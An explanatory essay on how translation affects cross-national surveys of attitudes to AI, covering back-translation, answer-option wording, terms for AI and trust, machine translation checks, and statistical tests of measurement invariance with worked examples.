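Back-translation, which the psychologist Richard Brislin described in 1970, lets researchers check a translation into a language they can't read. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used it for an experiment with 829 people in the United States, Australia, Germany and China. One translator translated the English questionnaire into German or Simplified Chinese, and a second translated that version back into English. The researchers then compared the two English texts and repeated both steps where a translation had gone wrong.

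A translation can be wrong even when the two English texts match perfectly. For example, a German translator might write "AI makes me nervous" as *KI macht mich nervös*, which the second translator turns back into "AI makes me nervous". But *nervös* can mean jittery or irritated, whereas the English statement is about apprehension, so a German who is merely tired of hearing about AI might agree with the German version. *KI beunruhigt mich* is arguably closer to the English, but it would come back as "AI worries me" and look like the worse translation. Back-translation therefore tends to favour literal translations over natural ones. It also can't detect a wrong level of politeness, because French *tu* and *vous* both come back as "you".

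The other procedure relies on discussion. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, describe its five parts, whose initials give it its name:

1. Translation: two or more translators work independently.
2. Review: the translators and researchers meet, compare the versions and agree on one.
3. Adjudication: an adjudicator decides whether that version is ready for testing.
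4. Pretesting: the team tries it out, usually in a small pilot survey, and revises it.
5. Documentation: the team records its decisions throughout.

If one translator wrote *nervös* and the other *beunruhigt*, the team would have to discuss at the review meeting what the question is meant to measure. Translators who don't know this tend to decide for themselves. The procedure costs more than back-translation, and teams with little time or money may shorten it.

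People can understand a question differently even when it is translated correctly. Metheney and Yehle give the example of asking Chinese respondents how many people live in their household. Because of the one-child policy, in force from 1980 to 2016, some may hesitate or give the official answer of three. To test whether software could identify such problems before translation, they gave 282 English survey questions to two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked for up to five aspects that would be hard to translate. In some cases they specified Spanish for people in Spain or Mandarin for people in mainland China. They also wrote questions with known problems, such as "How many peers do you have at work?", because people understand "peers" differently. The models' output included useful warnings about formality, sensitive subjects and concepts that do not exist in the other culture.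 Both models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. But asking for up to five difficulties encourages a model to list some for any question, so its warnings are best treated as points to discuss with a translator.

### Answer options

A mistranslated answer option can affect every question that uses it. In a chapter of Sha and Gabel's book, Sunghee Lee and colleagues measured this with data from a 2002–2003 survey of Latinos in the United States. The survey randomly assigned people who used English and Spanish about equally to an interview in one of the two languages; 182 completed it in English and 150 in Spanish. The Spanish group had fewer young people, perhaps because some quit the interview partway through, and the researchers adjusted for this.

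The Spanish questionnaire translated "strongly agree" as *mayormente de acuerdo*, which is closer to "mostly agree". People interviewed in Spanish chose this top option more often than people interviewed in English for all ten statements about their families, by about 8 percentage points on average. The gap was 15 points for "Things work well for us as a family" (70% in Spanish and 55% in English), but only 1 point for whether relatives feel close to each other. With groups this small, only two of the ten gaps were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

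Sunghee Lee and colleagues suggest that Spanish may evoke Latino norms, including the importance of family and a readiness to use the ends of a scale. The translation is a simpler possible explanation, since it takes less conviction to "mostly agree" than to "strongly agree". The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it had only one Spanish version of this scale. However, another of its results is evidence against a general readiness to use the ends of a scale. The survey also asked people how well they spoke, read and wrote each language. For five of these six skills, including speaking Spanish, people interviewed in Spanish chose *excelente* less often than comparable people interviewed in English chose "excellent".

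The middle options can cause the same kind of shift. Imagine everyone's opinion of a statement as a point on a line from strong opposition to strong support. The answer options divide the line into sections, and their labels determine where people place the boundaries. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, and English speakers choose "strongly agree" if they are more than one standard deviation above the middle. A translator then renders "somewhat agree" as "agree a little". People who agree fairly firmly find this too weak and choose the top option instead, which moves the boundary down to half a standard deviation. In this invented example, the answers change as follows:

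| Answer | Original wording | "Somewhat agree" becomes "agree a little" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16% | 31% |
| Somewhat agree | 34% | 19% |
| Somewhat disagree | 34% | 34% |
| Strongly disagree | 16% | 16% |

Nobody's opinion has changed, and half the respondents agree in both versions, but the share who strongly agree has nearly doubled. If researchers score the answers from 1 to 4, the average rises from 2.50 to 2.65. Reporting only the total who agree would avoid this error, but it would not help if the translation had moved the boundary between agreeing and disagreeing.

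The Latino survey also translated some answer options in two ways. For "rarely", it used *casi nunca* ("almost never") in some questions and *pocas veces* ("few times") in others. Sunghee Lee and colleagues calculated the gap between the Spanish and English percentages for each option relative to the English percentage, so 10% in English and 14% in Spanish would give a relative difference of 40%. The relative difference averaged 41% with *casi nunca* and 22% with *pocas veces*. For "some", it averaged 31% with *algo* and 21% with *regular*. They conclude that *pocas veces* and *regular* are the better translations, but the two versions appeared in questions on different subjects. *Casi nunca* appeared in questions about demanding friends and relatives, and *pocas veces* mostly in questions about discrimination, so the subject may account for some of the difference.

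Some common English answer options have no exact equivalent in many languages. In scales that run from "excellent" to "poor", translators have rendered "fair" as "average" in Chinese, "middling" in German and "somewhat poor" in Swedish. Hebrew and Swahili lack a good match for "neither agree nor disagree". Japanese surveys have used both *sansei* ("agree") and *sou omou* ("I think so"), and respondents expressed clearer opinions with *sou omou*. A Japanese poll that offers *sansei* could therefore make people look more undecided about AI than one that offers *sou omou*.

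### Words for AI, trust and autonomy

The usual Chinese term for AI is *rengong zhineng*. *Rengong* means "man-made", but on a customer service line it refers to the human agent. *Zhineng* is also the "smart" in the Chinese word for smartphone, so the term may sound closer to household gadgets than "artificial intelligence" does in English. One of the Swahili terms, *akili bandia*, contains an adjective that also describes counterfeit money. Such associations may have little influence once a term is familiar, just as few English speakers think of breaking a fast when they eat breakfast. They are more likely to affect people who first encounter the term in the questionnaire.

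Translators must choose how to render "autonomous" in Chinese. The everyday term for self-driving uses *zidong*, "automatic", which also describes doors and washing machines. Translators can instead use *zizhu*, which suggests being one's own master, to convey that a system makes its own decisions. Either word may be translated back into English as "autonomous", especially when the subject is a car, although an automatic machine sounds more predictable than one that is its own master.

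"Trust" is hard to translate because it can refer to several things. Spanish *confianza* covers both trust and confidence, so a Spanish speaker who has *confianza* in AI may think that it means well or only that it works. *GAAIS-J* (Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito, 2025), a study of AI attitudes in Japan, cites work suggesting that Japanese people may rely more on relationships and assurances than on a general trust in others. If so, a question about trusting "AI companies" in general may suit Japanese respondents badly. Asking whether people trust a system to do a specific task well leaves less for the translator to interpret.

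Translation can add grammatical information that the English does not contain. Carroll and colleagues asked people to choose between AI systems with different ethical features, and their English wording avoided gendered language. German nouns for people, such as developers, normally mark gender, and using only masculine forms may make readers think of men. The researchers used forms ending in *-innen*, an increasingly common way to include women, and alternated masculine and feminine where this did not work. The Chinese version needed no such adjustment. Some Germans dislike the newer forms, so the German wording may have caused a reaction that readers of the other versions did not have.

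Carroll and colleagues also tried not to suggest that AI has intentions, so they described a system as "designed to be fair in operation" instead of saying that it "is fair". Participants chose between two systems, which avoided the problem of answer options such as "somewhat agree". But the comparison then depends heavily on the short description of each ethical principle. If the Chinese word for "fair" sounds more or less attractive than the English one, part of the translation effect will look like a national preference.

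### Changing the term within English

Experiments in a single language show how much word choice can matter. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, randomly assigned 397 native English speakers, most of them in Britain, to one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot" and "computer program". Participants rated statements about the thing named, such as whether it was part of their everyday life. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in perceived familiarity, 36% for tangibility, 18% for competence, and between 11% and 14% for complexity, controllability and human-like qualities. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as less familiar than "computer program" and more human-like than most of the other terms.

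The terms made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and another term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing a system with humans makes people treat all ten terms as simply "not a human".

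The second experiment, with 622 people, repeated part of a well-known study of how people react when an algorithm takes over a manager's decisions. Participants read that an "algorithm", an "artificial intelligence", one of four other systems or a human manager was assigning maintenance work or evaluating an employee's phone calls. Overall, they trusted the decision more and considered it fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from an "artificial intelligence". But the "sophisticated statistical model" received the most favourable ratings of any system for evaluating calls and the least favourable for assigning work.

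The original study found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result for "computer program" and "robot", but participants trusted the system significantly less than a manager when it was called by any of the other four terms, including "algorithm". They conclude that the choice of term can decide whether a replication succeeds. This conclusion calls for some caution, because even the original word did not reproduce the original result. With only about 45 people for each term, chance could easily make the difference significant for some terms and not for others.

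Other experiments found smaller effects. According to Dreksler and colleagues, a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe asked people which applications use "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the answers hardly differed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of describing AI in human-like terms on 815 people in the United States whose main language was English. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

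Participants answered questions about topics such as loss of control, jobs and AI's overall effect on society before and after reading. The human-like wording had little or no effect. A separate group's views shifted substantially after reading articles warning of catastrophe, so the questions could measure a change. The results suggest that Carroll and colleagues' care not to imply intentions made little difference in English, at least for a single reading. Hou and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure has an effect.

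These experiments give a rough indication of how much translation could matter. The local term for AI could explain much of a national difference in how familiar or human-like AI seems. A difference in whether people expect AI to outperform doctors is harder to explain this way. The 44% figure is probably too high for translation, because "computer" and "sophisticated statistical model" differ more in meaning than two reasonable translations of "AI" would. The study also predates ChatGPT, which has made "AI" far more familiar. But translating a questionnaire changes every word in it, including the answer options, and small effects may add up.

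Langer and colleagues also found that the choice of term did not affect a seven-question measure of justice, but did affect answers to single questions about fairness and trust. They suggest that opposite effects on different questions may have cancelled each other out. If the same holds for translation, a set of questions should be less affected by translation errors than a single question, provided the errors do not all go in the same direction.

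### One attitude scale in Japanese and Spanish

The General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale has 20 statements, 12 favourable to AI and 8 unfavourable. For the Japanese version, two native speakers translated the statements independently, and the team combined their translations. A bilingual person then translated this version back into English, and the team settled discrepancies by agreeing on the meaning, even where this departed from the literal wording. The team collected 5,575 responses online in March 2025 and kept the 3,689 that passed attention checks.

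The statement "Organizations use AI unethically" had a loading of only 0.17 on the underlying attitude, so Japanese people who agreed with it were hardly more negative about AI in other respects. Yamaguchi and colleagues dropped it. They argue that trust in institutions tends to be higher in Japan, and that the statement may measure cynicism about organisations as well as attitudes to AI.

This is plausible, but a low loading can't show why a statement failed. The Japanese wording may have sounded stiff, or respondents may not have known what organisations do with AI. The Spanish version casts some doubt on a specifically Japanese explanation. Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025), in *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, had an expert committee review the translation before back-translating it, then surveyed 644 people. They removed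 four statements with loadings below 0.40. Judging by its number in the scale, one of them was the same statement about organisations. Someone can like AI and still think that companies misuse it, so the problem may be in the English original.

Both teams made sensible repairs, but the Japanese questionnaire now has 19 statements and the Spanish one has 16, so their average scores are based on partly different questions. The Spanish team also recruited its respondents through social networks and personal contacts, and 65% of them had a university education. Comparing only the statements that both versions share would fix the mismatch in questions but not the sampling problem.

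### Machine translation and its checks

Researchers can now translate a questionnaire into many languages in minutes. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a British government project on how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, recruited 784 people who answered in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin. Participants read short scenarios, such as a chat with a bank, and wrote or said what they would say next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 translated the scenarios and instructions from English.

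A team member fluent in French found that early translations had lost the conversational tone. The team therefore asked the model to translate the last line of each conversation into what a native speaker would say, and the instructions into professional survey language. For Spanish, French and Hindi, it also told the model to pay attention to grammatical gender. OpenAI's GPT-4o had strayed too far from the English when translating the conversations.

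The same model then translated the materials back into English in a separate session, without access to the original, which it might otherwise have repeated. One of the researchers reviewed each result. This check can find omissions, reversed meanings and invented details. But the model has the same training in both sessions, so if it treats *nervös* and "nervous" as equivalent in one direction, it will probably do so in the other. A different model or a human translator would be a more independent check.

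The team also asked participants whether the scenarios were easy to understand and whether any wording seemed awkward or confusing. Only 2.2% of clarity ratings were low, with no significant difference between languages. In Chinese, 18.9% of participants gave high scores for awkwardness, as did 13.3% in Hindi, compared with 6.7% to 9.0% in English, French and Spanish. The English text was the original, so its figure is a baseline for complaints that translation did not cause. Measured against that baseline, translation accounts for at most about 10 to 12 points of the Chinese figure. The team acknowledges that some of the Chinese and Hindi answers may reflect the translation.

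Ratings like these can detect stiff or confusing language, but respondents can't tell when a fluent translation has changed the meaning of a question, because they never see the original. In the foreword to Sha and Gabel's book, Daphna Oyserman and Norbert Schwarz warn that people usually find a meaning that makes sense to them and answer without complaint. A German reader would probably rate *KI macht mich nervös* as perfectly natural.

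Cognitive interviews, in which people explain a question in their own words or think aloud as they answer, can reveal this kind of error. If several Germans mention being irritated by constant advertising for AI, the researchers know that *nervös* is the wrong word. Gallup's test interviews showed in this way that people took "AI" to mean chatbots. *REALITYTEST* used three checks, but no cognitive interviews. Such interviews are slow and involve few people, so they can reveal a misunderstanding but not how many percentage points it adds to a result. To measure that, researchers need to randomly assign people to different wordings, ideally two translations in the same language, so that the comparison does not depend on bilinguals.

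## Statistical tests of whether a scale compares across languages

Researchers have to plan a wording experiment before the survey starts, but they can look for translation errors afterwards if the questionnaire measured one attitude with several questions, as the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale does. People who like AI more should give more favourable answers to all the questions, whereas a bad translation usually changes the answers to only one. Tests of measurement invariance use this difference to check whether a scale works the same way in each language.

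### The factor model

The tests assume that each answer depends on an attitude that nobody can observe directly. For person i in group g, the model of a question, or item, is:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

y(i, g) = ν(g) + λ(g) × η(i, g) + ε(i, g)

The attitude η and the random error ε vary from person to person. Each item has its own intercept ν and loading λ, which are the same for everyone in a group but may differ between groups.

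The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is at the zero point, which researchers usually set at the average of one group. The loading is how many points the expected answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. If a translation is easier to agree with than the original, its intercept is higher. If the translation partly measures something else, as *KI macht mich nervös* may measure irritation, its loading will probably be closer to zero.

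When researchers average the answers of a large group, the random errors cancel out:

average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude

They observe only the left-hand side. Germans could score higher than Britons because they like AI more, or because the German item has a different intercept or loading. Each level of invariance rules out some of these possibilities by requiring part of the model to be equal in every group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out what each level permits:

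| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | How the attitude varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | Average attitudes as well |

Metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships between variables because a constant error within one language does not affect them. If the German wording adds half a point to everyone's answer, the gap between young and old Germans stays the same. The half point matters only in comparisons between Germans and Britons.

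### Testing step by step

The usual method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which dates from 1971. An analyst comparing two language versions would proceed as follows:

1. Specify which items reflect the attitude, and fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each language. The software looks for the values that best reproduce the averages, variances and correlations in the data. If the model fits badly in one language, or some standardised loadings are below about 0.3 or 0.4, configural invariance is in doubt.
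2. Fit the model again with the loadings equal in both languages, and check how much worse it fits.
3. Make the intercepts equal too, and check again.
4. If the fit has hardly worsened, set one group's average attitude to zero and estimate the other's.

Adding constraints almost always makes the fit at least slightly worse, so the analyst needs a limit on how much worse it can get. The traditional chi-square test is too strict for large surveys, because with thousands of respondents even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Most researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 means a perfect fit, and the common rule is that it may fall by no more than about 0.01 at each step.

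*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which tests WVS questions in 60 countries, traces this conventional rule to simulations with only two groups. Other researchers have proposed allowing a fall of 0.02 when testing the loadings in surveys with more than ten groups. A scale can therefore pass or fail depending on which rule the analyst follows.

### One mistranslated item in four

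The numbers in this example are invented. A scale has four favourable statements about AI, each answered from 1 to 7, and 1,000 people answer it in each of two languages. The two groups have the same distribution of attitudes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first three translations are perfect. The fourth statement says that AI "does good", but the translator chose a verb that means "is useful", which is easier to agree with and raises the average answer to that statement by 0.8 points.

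| Statement | Loading | Original | Translation with one error | Perfect translation, but attitude higher by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.20 |
| Scale average | | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

The mistranslation makes the second group look 0.2 points more favourable to AI. If the random errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin on this difference is about 0.1 points either way, so a researcher would report a statistically significant gap between two groups with identical attitudes. Interviewing more people would shrink the margin but not the false difference.

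The last column shows a real difference of the same size. It gives the same scale average as the mistranslation, but it raises all four items in proportion to their loadings, while the mistranslation raises only one. A model with intercepts held equal across languages cannot reproduce an increase in only one item, so the CFI would fall from 1.00 to about 0.90, far more than the rule allows.

A smaller translation error could still pass the test. If the translation raised answers to the fourth item by a quarter of a point, the CFI would fall by only about 0.01, and the scale averages would differ by 0.06. That difference would be harmless in most polls, but it could change the order of a ranking in which adjacent countries are a few hundredths of a point apart.

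Few researchers test for measurement invariance, and many scales fail when they do. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) examined 929 published comparisons between groups and found that only 4% had undergone such a test. In the paper's own 174 tests, scalar invariance held in 26% and invariance failed completely in 58%. The comparisons included experimental groups as well as existing ones, so translation cannot be the only reason for failure. Tests of AI attitude scales have also had mixed results.

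### When scalar invariance fails

The simplest repair is partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the suspect item have a different intercept in each language and estimates the attitudes from the items that remain equal across languages. In the example, the first three statements would correctly show no difference. Leitgöb and colleagues report a proposal that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough, while other researchers want at least half of the items to be equal. Simulation studies have produced conflicting results on whether partial invariance is good enough.

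Partial invariance assumes that the analyst has correctly identified which items work the same way across groups. This is easy when one item in four is faulty but hard when two are. In a study of many countries, the comparable items may also differ from pair to pair. Brazil and Japan may share one set and Brazil and India another, so the two comparisons would measure slightly different things.

The alignment method, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the search. It starts from the configural model, which fits equally well whatever average attitude the analyst assigns to each group, because the intercepts can adjust to offset any difference. Alignment then chooses the averages and spreads that make most intercepts and loadings nearly equal across groups and leave a few very different. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, who include both inventors, the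 method should work if less than about 20% of the intercepts and loadings differ between groups, and it sometimes works when half of them do.

The percentage matters less than whether the true situation is also the simplest explanation of the data. Suppose the translator had made the first three statements more attractive by about the same amount and translated only the fourth correctly. The simplest explanation would then be that the second group likes AI more and that something is wrong with the fourth statement. Alignment would arrive at this explanation and flag the only correct translation as the outlier.

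In the 60-country study, alignment was the only method that gave usable averages. Respondents had rated how essential free elections, civil rights and women's equality are to democracy, and the scale failed the test of scalar invariance. Under alignment, between 37% and 55% of countries had deviating intercepts, depending on the item, well above the usual limits. The study still accepted the aligned averages because alignment recovered the averages in simulated data almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98. However, the simulation used alignment's own estimates as the true values, so it shows that alignment can recover such a pattern but not that the pattern exists in the WVS.

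A third method, Bayesian approximate invariance, allows every intercept and loading to differ a little between groups. The analyst assumes that each difference between two groups comes from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has a variance of 0.01, about 95% of differences should be smaller than 0.2. The method assumes that there are many small differences and that they cancel out. It would suit 40 competent translations that are each slightly off in random directions, but it would handle the mistranslated statement badly, pulling its shift of 0.8 towards zero and distorting the estimates for the good items.

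Anchoring vignettes require extra questions. A survey might ask people how much they trust AI, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and also describe two fictional people. Anna lets a program choose her medicine without consulting a doctor, and Ben uses a chatbot for recipes but checks all its answers. Respondents rate Anna's and Ben's trust on the same scale as their own. If the translation of "a great deal" means something closer to "quite a lot", respondents will choose it more readily for themselves, but also for Anna and Ben. Researchers therefore ignore the labels and record whether each respondent's own rating is below Ben's, between the two, or above Anna's.

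This correction needs two assumptions. Respondents must apply the same standard to themselves as to Anna and Ben, which fails if they exaggerate their own trust to seem modern but judge Ben strictly. They must also agree, whatever language they read, on how much trust each character shows. Where doctors are scarce, though, Anna may seem desperate rather than trusting. The vignettes need translating too, and an error in Anna's story would shift the reference point for everyone who reads that version.

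Leitgöb and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can make every scale comparable across languages, and that researchers must sometimes conclude that invariance does not hold. Researchers can still report results for each language separately, but they cannot say which language group is more favourable to AI.

### What the tests cannot detect

Most headlines about public opinion on AI rest on a single question, and the factor model cannot test whether a single question compares across languages. For example, the WVS question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity gives one average answer per country. That average depends on both the intercept and the country's average attitude, so a difference in either could explain any gap between two countries.

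With only three items, analysts can test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across languages, but not whether the items reflect a single factor in each language. Three items have three variances and three covariances, exactly enough to estimate three loadings and three error variances, so the configural model always fits perfectly. For a single question, researchers need other evidence, such as vignettes, two randomly assigned translations, or bilinguals randomly assigned to a language.

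Longer scales have a different weakness. Suppose all four translated statements in the example are slightly too attractive, and the average answers rise by 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.20. These are exactly the averages that a real difference in attitude would produce. In general, if a language shifts every answer by some amount c times its loading, then

(intercept + loading × c) + loading × attitude = intercept + loading × (attitude + c)

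The left side describes a measurement error and the right side a more favourable population, and no analysis of the answers can distinguish them. The scale can pass the test even if the shifts are only roughly proportional to the loadings. If every item rose by 0.20, each would be within 0.04 points of the proportional pattern, and the scale would easily pass.

Such a shift can arise when a scale has only favourable statements and people agree more readily in one language. Adding unfavourable statements helps expose this habit. But if hazards seem less frightening in English, as in the Italian experiments, people who read the scale in English will agree more with the favourable statements and less with the unfavourable ones. In the test, this would look like a true difference. A scale that passes may therefore still contain a language effect, which only an experiment that changes the language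 can measure.

The tenth round of the European Social Survey, held during the pandemic, provided a natural check on this weakness because nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Without an interviewer to impress, people probably reported less trust in others and in politics, so there was a known reason why the countries' figures were not comparable. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested whether invariance analysis would detect this problem and concluded that passing the test does not guarantee equivalent measurements.

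### Whether failing the test matters

A scale can still mislead after passing these tests. Some researchers also argue that failing them does not prevent a scale from being perfectly usable. The political scientist Christian Welzel, vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, published this argument with three colleagues in 2021. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, as did Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered both in *Against the Mainstream*. The dispute is about general values, but it also applies to international rankings of attitudes to AI.

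Welzel and colleagues argue that non-invariance is a by-product of different group averages on closed scales, which have a lowest and a highest answer. Welzel's *Measurement Equivalence?* explains that correlations have less room to vary as a country's average approaches one end. If 50% and 60% of people in one country accept two yes/no statements about AI, the correlation between the statements can be at most 0.82. If 85% and 95% accept them in a more enthusiastic country, the maximum is 0.55. The statements therefore seem less closely related in the second country, even if everyone there understands them in the same way.

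Meuleman and colleagues reply that some versions of factor analysis are designed for ordered answer categories. These treat "strongly agree" as everything above some threshold on a continuous scale, so having many answers in the top category does not by itself make the underlying attitudes look less related. This answers much of the objection, although any method has little information to use when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Welzel and colleagues respond that the artefact is mathematically proven and makes the standard tests inconclusive when averages differ widely.

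A failed test does not prove a misunderstanding, especially when one country's answers crowd at the end of the scale, but that does not mean failure is usually harmless. In the example of the mistranslated statement, the two groups had the same attitudes and their answers were near the middle of the scale, so the scale's fixed endpoints could not have caused the failure.

The factor model is reflective, meaning that in the model one underlying attitude causes the answers. Welzel and colleagues hold that value indices are often formative, meaning that the items add up to the concept and need not be correlated. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a researcher can add up beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers avoid wine. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gave too few theoretical reasons for treating values this way and ignored how hard formative indices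 are to validate.

Whether a factor model is appropriate for questions about AI depends on the questionnaire. An index that adds up AI use at work, at school and at home is formative, so the three items need not correlate strongly. Statements such as "AI is exciting" and "I am impressed by what AI can do" are meant to reflect one attitude, so the factor model is appropriate. A formative index still needs accurate translation. If the word for "spirits" in one language also covers strong beer, a total for alcohol consumption will be wrong however the researcher classifies the index.

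Welzel has long preferred to judge a scale by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), he complains that researchers discard constructs with strong "external linkages" because their items lack internal coherence. In the 2021 article, Welzel and colleagues applied this standard to an index of emancipative values and concluded that non-invariance did not make the index worse at explaining and predicting other variables.

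Meuleman and colleagues consider this circular, because correlating scores across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer and colleagues accept that a narrow use of factor analysis can mislead, but warn that results can fit a theory and still be biased, for instance by response styles. This objection is stronger for translation than for most other problems. If one of 40 countries has a badly translated scale, its score may be far too high while the correlation between the scores and national income barely changes. The external evidence would not reveal the error, and a comparison between that country and its neighbour would be wrong.

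**Averaging.** Bratt also reports Welzel's argument that country averages cancel out the random errors in individual answers. This is correct, but a mistranslation shifts the answers of everyone who reads it in the same direction, so the average keeps the whole error. Bratt makes the same reservation about systematic errors.

These positions partly concern different questions. Researchers testing whether richer countries tend to be more sceptical of AI can tolerate errors in individual countries, provided the errors are unrelated to wealth. But the claim that Danes are more optimistic than Americans depends on only two averages, so an error in either could make it wrong.

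The choice of method also affects results more for some scales than for others. Bratt compared simple averages with aligned scores for social and political trust, using 546,954 respondents in 39 countries and 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. In most rounds, more than 20% of the intercepts and loadings for political trust differed between countries. Yet in every round, the simple averages correlated with the aligned scores at 0.983 or higher for political trust and 0.994 or higher for social trust, so they would be adequate for describing how trust differs across Europe.

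Bratt points out that a correlation of 0.98 can hide a large error for one or two countries. Simple averages also made the results look too precise. In the latest round, the overlap between countries' 95% intervals for political trust was 5.5% with simple averages and 10.1% with alignment. The agreement between the methods does not rule out an error common to all the items, which would affect both methods. These trust questions have been in use since 2002, so their results may not carry over to a newly translated AI scale.

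### Separating method bias from cultural content

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, found that the choice of method matters a great deal for one scale. They argue that psychologists developed invariance testing to select individuals fairly. An employer who tests applicants wants to remove the influence of their cultural background, but a researcher who does the same when comparing societies may remove what the study is meant to measure. They therefore recommend deciding in advance which causes of a difference are part of the concept being measured and which are method biases, such as a bad translation or an unusual sample.

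A reanalysis of data from 30 countries examined an eight-statement scale of system justification, the belief that one's society is fair and legitimate. The alignment method, which estimates country scores while allowing for statements that work differently across countries, classified 52% of the scale's intercepts and loadings as non-invariant. The raw and aligned country scores correlated at only 0.44. Alignment shrank the differences between countries, and Turkey, Serbia and Greece, which had the lowest raw scores, ended up slightly above India, which had one of the highest.

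Kusano and colleagues then compared both sets of scores with outside measures. The raw scores correlated at 0.60 with the quality of a country's government, and they correlated more strongly than the aligned scores with two of the three measures. The relationships held after adjusting for each sample's average age and share of women. Kusano and colleagues conclude that people in badly governed countries really think their system is unfair, and that alignment had removed part of a true difference.

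This is good evidence against accepting aligned scores automatically, but weaker evidence that the raw scores are unbiased. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the article, simulated data like these with different intercepts across countries. These differences could inflate the correlation with an outside measure when the bias ran in the same direction as the true differences, and weaken it when the bias ran the other way. A high correlation may therefore come partly from the bias. The commentary adds that adjusting total scores for age and sex does not fix a fault in a single item, and recommends modelling the causes of non-invariance explicitly.

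Suppose that Spanish and British respondents have similar attitudes to AI overall, but the Spanish ones agree much more with the statement "AI will take people's jobs". The intercept of this item is then higher in Spanish. If the translator wrote something closer to "AI will change people's jobs", which is easier to accept, the difference is a method bias, and the researcher should correct or drop the item. If Spaniards agree more because unemployment is a more familiar threat to them, the difference is part of what they think about AI, and dropping the item would make the scale more invariant but lose that information.

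The factor model gives the same result in both cases, so the researcher would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a second, independent translation tested on randomly chosen Spanish respondents.

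## Test results for scales of attitudes to AI

Researchers have tested at least four scales about AI or robots for invariance across languages. One narrowly passed the test of scalar invariance. A second passed or failed depending on how the researchers grouped its questions, and the other two failed. Many more translated scales have passed a test of scalar invariance among people who all read the same translation, but those results provide little evidence about whether scores can be compared between languages.

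### Where scalar invariance failed

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people in early 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal, including a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The polling company Ipsos translated the German questionnaire into English, then translated the English version into the other languages, so an error in the first step could have reached every country except Germany.

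The invariance test used the 7,903 people who rated at least one item. In a model with one attitude behind all six ratings, requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.002, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.015, more than the usual limit of 0.01. In a model with separate attitudes to non-lethal and lethal uses, the CFI fell by 0.001 and then 0.009. Jungherr and colleagues write in the main text that scalar invariance holds for the two-attitude model, but in the appendix they call the result borderline and advise readers to treat the country averages as approximate, which is the safer reading.

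The improvement suggests that part of the failure reflects real differences in opinion about lethal uses. British respondents rated the non-lethal uses about 0.6 points higher than the lethal ones, while the gap was about 0.2 in China. In a one-attitude model, this difference has to appear as a difference in intercepts, as if the lethal items worked differently in the two countries. In a two-attitude model, it can appear as a real difference in how people feel about lethal uses. Translation is a less likely explanation because it could produce the same pattern only by softening or hardening all three lethal items. Jungherr and colleagues report no partial-invariance model, so it is unclear which items or countries caused the rest of the failure.

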